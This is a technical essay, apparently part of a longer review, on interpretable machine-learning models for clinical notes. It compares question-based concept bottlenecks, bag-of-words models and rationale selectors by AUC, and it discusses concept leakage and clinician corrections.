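In 2025, Cinà and colleagues found that the literature still lacked a systematic treatment of the arguments about explainable AI in health care, and they set out to appraise seven of them. According to *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare*, post-hoc methods dominate current clinical AI. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 18.8% of studies used any form of explainability. Most of those relied on heat maps computed afterwards, and inherently interpretable designs remained largely unexplored. Brain scans are among the hardest cases for Rudin's proposal, so their neglect is less surprising here than it would be for tables of laboratory results.

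Rigorous validation is also scarce. Kishore and Navaneethan (2026), in *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, reviewed work published up to December 2025 on foundation models, the large pretrained models that developers adapt to many tasks. In a search that was not exhaustive, they found no randomised evaluation of such a model in diabetes care, though one trial of a language-model tool was planned. They rate traditional risk scores as fully auditable and task-specific neural networks as partly auditable through post-hoc explanations. They rate the auditability of foundation models as structurally limited because of the models' size and undisclosed training data.

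These ratings are two computer scientists' judgements, not measurements, but they reflect a real change since Rudin wrote. She compared interpretable models with networks trained for one task, whereas a hospital may now be offered a general-purpose model that it can neither interpret nor retrain. Kishore and Navaneethan fault risk scores for missing relevant features and do not propose returning to them. They call for prospective trials, better-calibrated probabilities and models that estimate the effect of treatment. The asthma case also required such an estimate, because the hospital needed to know how asthmatic patients would fare without intensive care.

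## Clinical-note classifiers built from readable features

Anyone applying Rudin's argument to clinical notes first has to decide what the model will base its predictions on. It could count single words or named findings, or use one passage for the whole prediction.

Words are the easiest readable features to extract. *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* (Naylor, French and colleagues, 2021) compared readable and unreadable models that predict whether a patient will die in hospital, using MIMIC-III notes limited to what doctors would know at admission. The table gives each model's AUC out of 100.

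| Model | What a person can read | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BigBird, a transformer for long texts | Nothing directly | 83.6 |
| Logistic regression | One weight per term | 81.1 |
| Random forest | Nothing directly | 79.3 |
| Additive model | One curve per term | 76.5 |
| Boosted rules | 50 one-line rules | 73.5 |
| Optimised decision tree | One small tree | 51.0 |

Logistic regression scored only 2.5 points below BigBird, but it has a weight for every term in its vocabulary, far too many for a clinician to check. The 50 rules are short enough to read, but they scored 10 points below BigBird. The decision tree was no better than guessing because the search for the best tree ran out of time, and three other readable methods never finished. The additive model did worse than logistic regression despite being more flexible, so its result may be due to how the researchers trained it rather than to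 its design.

Naylor and colleagues could also check the explanation methods against logistic regression, where the true contribution of each term is known. For one patient, SHAP's list of top terms matched the true list except for one term. LIME's list shared only two terms with the true list, "intubated" and "unrespons" (a shortened form of "unresponsive"). A second result is harder to dismiss than this single example. The researchers scored explanations by infidelity, which measures how badly an explanation predicts the effect of random input noise on the output. For the additive model, the true contributions scored slightly worse than both LIME and SHAP. Naylor and colleagues call this counterintuitive, and it is another reason to distrust rankings based on altered inputs.

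### Asking questions about each note

Named findings are easier to read than thousands of words, but until recently somebody had to extract them by hand. *CHiLL* (McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model instead. For each note, the model answers a list of yes-or-no questions, and a logistic regression predicts the outcome from the answers. The language model, Flan-T5, is openly available and fits on a single graphics processor, so a hospital would not have to send its notes to an outside company.

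The answer to question $q$ is a number between 0 and 1, and the prediction is a weighted sum of the answers, converted to a probability by $\sigma$:

$$a_q = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}, \qquad p = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_q w_q\, a_q\Big)$$

The software splits a long note into at most four chunks of 512 tokens and keeps the highest answer from any chunk. If one chunk mentions suspected pneumonia and a later one rules it out, the software keeps the earlier "yes".

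A radiologist on the team wrote 105 questions, such as "Does this patient have an enlarged heart?", for sorting chest X-ray reports under 12 labels. The other three tasks were predicting readmission within 30 days, death in hospital, and a set of diseases. For these, the researchers asked about the ten most common diagnosis codes, whether the patient had a chronic illness, and whether the condition was life-threatening. These three tasks therefore don't show how well a clinician's own questions would work.

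The table gives the AUC for each task. The bag-of-words models are logistic regressions on weighted word counts that ignore word order.

| Model | Readmission | Death | Diseases | X-ray reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical BERT | 0.661 | 0.874 | 0.820 | 0.991 |
| Bag of words, 30,000 terms | 0.694 | 0.872 | 0.830 | 0.952 |
| Bag of words, 100 terms | 0.613 | 0.787 | 0.697 | 0.881 |
| CHiLL, 12 or 105 questions | 0.626 | 0.806 | 0.719 | 0.889 |
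| Flan-T5 asked for the outcome directly | 0.579 | 0.816 | 0.711 | 0.800 |

CHiLL's AUC was between 0.07 and 0.11 below the best model on each task. It loses accuracy by reducing a whole note to a dozen answers. Adding up weighted factors does not seem to be the problem, because a linear model with 30,000 terms matched or beat Clinical BERT on the first three tasks. When limited to a similarly small set of 100 terms, the bag-of-words model did slightly worse than CHiLL on every task. McInerney and colleagues also removed X-ray questions at random, and the results suggested that adding more questions would improve the model.

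The gap on X-ray reports is probably larger than it would be in practice. The labels came from software that searches the report's text for each condition, and reports often name the condition. Models that use all the words can pick up those mentions, while the radiologist's questions were mostly about signs of the condition.

### How well the weights matched a radiologist's expectations

The radiologist had also marked which questions should support each of the 12 X-ray labels. McInerney and colleagues ranked the questions by their learned weights and checked whether the marked ones ranked above the others. The AUC averaged 0.67, where 0.5 is chance, and exceeded 0.5 for 10 of the 12 labels. For five labels, the question with the largest weight was one the radiologist had marked.

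The paper describes the weights as aligning well with clinical expectations, which is generous for an average of 0.67. But the radiologist's marks were incomplete, and when he later reviewed the 15 main weights for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), he judged that most made sense.

The weight for "apical lucency", a dark area at the top of the lung that can indicate air outside the lung, counted against atelectasis, even though such air can cause it. The researchers suspect that radiologists who find this more urgent problem often do not mention the atelectasis. If so, the model had learned a reporting habit that would be wrong about the patient. Researchers could see this from the weight without having to guess which reports to examine.

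Readers can also use the separate answers and weights to locate an error. In one report, the language model correctly found consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), a common sign of pneumonia, but the linear model gave it a negative weight. The prediction of pneumonia was right anyway, so an accuracy check would have missed the fault. In another report, the model predicted fluid in the lungs, which contradicted the official label. The radiologist looked at the answers, reread the report and concluded that the label was wrong.

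### Correcting one answer

An invented readmission model shows what a clinician can do with this structure. The model starts from −2.0 and adds a weight for each question with the answer "yes":

| Finding | Answer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −2.0 |
| Heart failure | Yes | +1.2 |
| Home oxygen | Yes | +0.9 |
| Lives alone | Yes | +0.5 |
| Total | | 0.6 |

The probability of readmission is $1/(1+e^{-0.6})$, or 0.65. The clinician checks the note and finds that the patient's husband, not the patient, uses oxygen at home. Changing that answer to "no" removes 0.9, which leaves a total of −0.3 and a probability of 0.43. If the hospital arranges a follow-up visit for anyone above 0.5, this patient no longer qualifies after the correction.

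A highlight on "home oxygen" could have led the clinician to the same sentence. But it would not show whether the classifier had misread the sentence or had used the words in some other way, and it would not give a corrected probability. Deleting the phrase and rerunning the classifier would produce a number, but for an altered note, with all the problems of deletion tests. In the readable model, 0.43 is exactly the output for a patient with heart failure who lives alone and has no home oxygen. The list also shows the questions answered "no", so a clinician can spot a finding that the software missed, which a highlight would leave unmarked.

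The correction is also limited because the weight of 0.9 was learned from the language model's answers, not from the truth. If the language model often mistakes relatives' oxygen for the patient's, 0.9 reflects those errors, and a true "yes" might deserve a higher weight. McInerney and colleagues found a possible example. Coronary artery disease was among the main factors in their readmission model but not in a model trained on the true diagnosis codes, a difference they attribute to mistakes in the language model's answers.

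The clinician also has to find the wrong answer. Recent language models make few mistakes on some extraction tasks. *Leveraging Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Interpretable Pancreatic Cystic Lesion Feature Extraction* (2025) reports 97% to 98% accuracy for features of pancreatic cysts in radiology reports. But if a model gives 12 answers per patient, each is right 97% of the time, and errors are independent, about 31% of patients ($1 - 0.97^{12}$) will have at least one wrong answer. Nobody can see why the model answered as it did, so the clinician can find the error only by checking the note.

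That is feasible only if the note contains the answer to the question. McInerney and colleagues warn against questions such as "Is the patient at risk of death?" in a model that predicts death. The answer would improve the prediction, but it would repeat the original problem and leave the clinician with another unexplained judgement. They recommend questions whose answers a reader can verify, such as whether the heart is enlarged, but doubt that busy clinicians will always check. Their own question about life-threatening conditions arguably fails this standard.

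### Finding the questions worth asking

A fixed list of questions omits any that its writers didn't think of, and several groups now use language models to search for better questions. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) describes BC-LLM, a method that repeatedly drops one question, has a language model suggest replacements based on phrases associated with the outcome, and decides whether to accept one using data the language model did not see.

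One test of BC-LLM sought to improve a hospital's existing model for readmission after heart failure, which relied on laboratory results and other tabular data. Adding four questions about the notes raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.64 on 500 patients. The 95% interval for the new model runs from 0.58 to 0.70, so the gain is uncertain. The questions covered information that tables rarely record, such as drug use, and four clinicians rated them as more relevant than the factors in the original model. However, BC-LLM averages the predictions of several small models with different questions, so a clinician would have more to read than a single list of four questions.

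*Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes HACHI, a system in which a language model proposes the questions, and clinicians and data scientists review the resulting linear model after each round. One team used it to build a five-question model that detects brain injuries in children who came to emergency departments with head trauma. The first version had a surprisingly high AUC of 0.92, and the team could see why by reading its questions.

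One question was whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. The answer reflected how doctors wrote the note rather than the patient's condition. Another question was about a brain bleed, which doctors usually know about only after a scan. The team found that many children had arrived from other hospitals already diagnosed. After the team excluded these patients and changed the instructions, the AUC fell to 0.90. If a black-box model had highlighted "bleed", the highlight would probably have looked like good evidence, because a bleed is what a clinician would look for.

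The reviewers also found that the model worked much better at one hospital campus (0.93) than at the other (0.71). Giving the two campuses equal weight in training raised the lower figure to 0.80 without reducing the higher one. Finding this gap required testing each campus separately, because reading the questions would not have been enough.

The team also made a more doubtful fix when some weights contradicted clinical intuition. They changed the software to accept only questions whose weights had the sign that the language model expected. This makes a model look sensible even when its data are flawed. In the pneumonia project, such a rule would have rejected the asthma term, and that project's researchers might never have discovered the dangerous pattern in their data. The pattern could still have affected predictions through correlated factors.

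In HACHI's second project, the first ten-question model for kidney injury after surgery had an AUC of 0.60 because its instructions covered only the patient's characteristics. The clinicians pointed out that the type of operation often matters more. The second version included it, along with more specific questions, and reached 0.70, and the third reached 0.73. On patients from a later period, the three versions had AUCs of 0.61, 0.77 and 0.76.

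Both final models beat existing clinical scores applied to the same notes, but Feng and colleagues compared them only with other readable models, so the results do not show how much accuracy a black box would have added. Each round took the team one or two hours, far less than designing features by hand. *SNOW*, a system that generates features without any clinician, came close to manual work in one small comparison. *Scaling Clinician-Grade Feature Generation from Clinical Notes with Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) reports that SNOW's AUC for predicting the return of prostate cancer in 147 patients was 0.761, against 0.771 for features that clinicians had designed and extracted. But without reviewers, nobody would catch a feature that should not be on the list, such as the brain bleed.

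### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, then computes its output only from them. CHiLL fits this description, but the original design trains a single neural network to predict the concepts from labelled examples. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) notes that an earlier method for text, which queried GPT-4 several times per text, had been tried on only 250 texts per dataset. The paper presents a design that can handle more than 500,000.

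On easy tasks, the bottleneck can reduce accuracy very little. *AnyBottle* (2026) reports a news-article classifier that uses about 94 concepts and is 90.4% accurate, within 0.2 points of the network it imitates. Clinical coding is harder. In *ShifaMind*, Sved and Lu (2026) tested a strict bottleneck with 160 concepts on the 50 most common diagnosis codes in MIMIC-IV (after replacing three that notes rarely document). They compared it with LAAT, an attention-based coding model, and with their own design. F1 and AUC are averages over the codes.

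| Model | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| LAAT | 0.711 | 0.947 |
| Strict concept bottleneck | 0.164 | 0.699 |
| ShifaMind | 0.712 | 0.942 |
| ShifaMind without its concept component | 0.689 | 0.936 |

The strict bottleneck lost 0.25 in AUC, more than twice CHiLL's largest loss, but this probably overstates how much AUC such a design must lose. The 160 concepts include "gout", "diabetes" and "copd", which are nearly the names of some of the codes. Anyone with accurate answers for those concepts could easily assign the matching codes. The network's failure to do so suggests that it learned the concepts or their weights badly. Sved and Lu also trained each model only once.

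ShifaMind recovers the accuracy by giving up the feature that allowed the correction in the readmission example. It displays a score for each concept, but a separate branch of the network produces those scores, and the diagnosis does not use them. If a clinician changed "insulin" from "yes" to "no" on the screen, the predicted codes would stay the same. The diagnosis comes from 768 numbers that the network computes using 160 internal queries, one for each concept. Sved and Lu acknowledge that they have not shown that each query detects the concept it is named after. In the last row of the table, the model keeps most of its accuracy when an ordinary summary of the note replaces these queries.

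Masking the words for a diagnosis's five most closely associated concepts lowered its probability by 0.134 on average, compared with 0.020 for the patient's other diagnoses. This is evidence that the model responds to relevant words, but any good coding model should do so. The displayed concept scores are therefore a kind of post-hoc explanation, even though the software presents them as part of the model.

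*Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (Narain, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses concepts that affect the model's output. The model identifies past cases of acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe lung failure, among 1,953 intensive-care patients. It combines concepts predicted from tabular data with a language model's answers about the notes. Adding these answers improved accuracy and the other performance measures by about 10%. Among 50 further patients, the share of ARDS cases the model found rose from 57% to 95%.

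One patient in the study had ARDS, but the language model wrongly reported a cardiac arrest, which pushed the prediction to "no ARDS". Correcting that answer produced the right diagnosis. This is a real case of what the home-oxygen example describes.

Their larger test of corrections is less convincing. They changed some of the concept values for patients the model had misclassified. Replacing values with the average over all patients, which contains no information about the individual, still fixed 17 of 22 missed ARDS cases. The change helped only because the researchers applied it to predictions they already knew were wrong. A clinician would not know which predictions are wrong, and the same change could make a correct prediction wrong.

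Another of the language model's questions was whether the discharge summary suggested ARDS. McInerney and colleagues warn against this sort of question because it repeats the task. In one case it led to a false alarm, which the researchers fixed by changing the answer to "no". A clinician who made that change would in effect be supplying the diagnosis.

### Information hidden in a concept's value

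A bottleneck can also mislead when every concept has a sensible name, because the number behind the name may contain something else. Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines two forms. Inter-concept leakage means that the value for one concept contains information about others. Task leakage means that the predicted value $\hat{C}_i$ reveals more about the outcome $Y$ than the true concept $C_i$ does:

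$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other.

Suppose a network learns the home-oxygen concept and the readmission prediction together. For a patient without home oxygen, the value should be 0. But missed appointments also predict readmission, and the list has no concept for them. The network can improve its predictions by outputting 0.3 for home oxygen when a note mentions missed appointments. With a weight of 0.9, this adds 0.27 to the total. A clinician who sees that the patient does not use home oxygen and changes 0.3 to 0 would be right about the patient but would make the prediction worse by removing the information about missed appointments.

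Feng and colleagues give a similar example with birds. If a bird does not have a grey breast, a person would score that feature 0, while a network might output 0.2 because the breast is blue or the head is grey. They say the risk is especially severe when the network learns the concepts and the final prediction together.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is hard to notice because it does not directly harm accuracy. The paper proposes measuring it by checking whether the predicted concepts reveal more about the label than the true concepts do. This check requires true values for the concepts. Narain and colleagues claim that their notes-based answers reduce leakage, but their main evidence is higher mutual information between the true and predicted diagnoses. That measures how often the model is right, which leakage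 could also increase.

They also argue that leakage is less likely because doctors wrote the notes independently of the labelling. But the expert who assigned the ARDS labels did so by reading the patients' notes, X-ray reports and heart scans, the same kinds of documents the language model used.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that rounding every value to 0 or 1 reduces leakage but does not eliminate it. CHiLL avoids the main cause of leakage because its language model never learns from the outcomes, but its graded answers may still contain information that the questions don't ask for. Rounding them to "yes" or "no" lowered the AUC from 0.626 to 0.603 for readmission, from 0.806 to 0.719 for death and from 0.889 to 0.828 for X-ray reports. McInerney and colleagues attribute the benefit of graded answers to the uncertainty they express.

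One comparison in the results suggests that this is not the whole explanation. Graded answers about ten diagnosis codes predicted death with an AUC of 0.752, compared with 0.697 for the actual codes. Errors in the codes may account for part of the difference. But a patient with severe heart failure may also get a more confident "yes" than one with a mild case, and then the value labelled "heart failure" partly measures severity. A hospital that wants each value to measure only what its label describes would have to use rounded answers and accept the extra loss of accuracy, between 0.02 and 0.09 on these three tasks.

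### Selecting a passage before classifying

The two-part models in ERASER guarantee which text the classifier used, because it sees only the passage that a selector has picked. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced an influential version in 2016, in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. If $z_t$ is 1 when the selector keeps word $t$ and 0 otherwise, training minimises

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

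The $\lambda_1$ term penalises long selections, and the $\lambda_2$ term penalises scattered ones, so the selector learns to keep a few continuous phrases. Keeping or dropping a word is an all-or-nothing choice with no gradient, which makes the selector and the classifier hard to train together.

Jain, Wiegreffe, Pinter and Wallace, who had been on opposite sides of the attention debate, proposed a simpler procedure in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020). They train an ordinary classifier, use an attribution method to find its highest-scoring words, and then train a new classifier that sees only those words. It doesn't matter much if the attribution scores misrepresent the original classifier, because that classifier no longer makes the predictions. If the scores pick useless words, the new classifier will be measurably inaccurate.

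In both versions, however, the selector is usually a neural network that processes the whole note, and nothing explains why it selects one passage over another. Suppose a note records that a patient uses home oxygen and also that she walks two miles a day. If the selector keeps only the passage about oxygen, the classifier will reasonably predict readmission, but the explanation won't show why the selector left out the walking.

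When the two parts are trained together, the selector can even encode its prediction in the words it selects. For example, it could select "and" for patients it predicts will return and "the" for everyone else. The classifier would learn this code and predict well. The display would accurately show the words the classifier used, but a clinician would learn nothing from them. This is the same leakage problem as before, but through a passage instead of a concept. Training the parts separately means the selector is no longer rewarded for producing such a code, but its choice of passage can still reflect a prediction the original classifier made using the rest of the note.

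A clinician who thinks the selector chose the wrong passage can give the classifier a different one, but cannot correct a single fact and see its effect, as they could with the list of findings. The design also suits billing codes, where one phrase can be enough to justify a code, better than it suits predicting readmission. In the invented example, the risk of readmission depends on heart failure, oxygen and living alone, which a discharge summary may mention in three different places.
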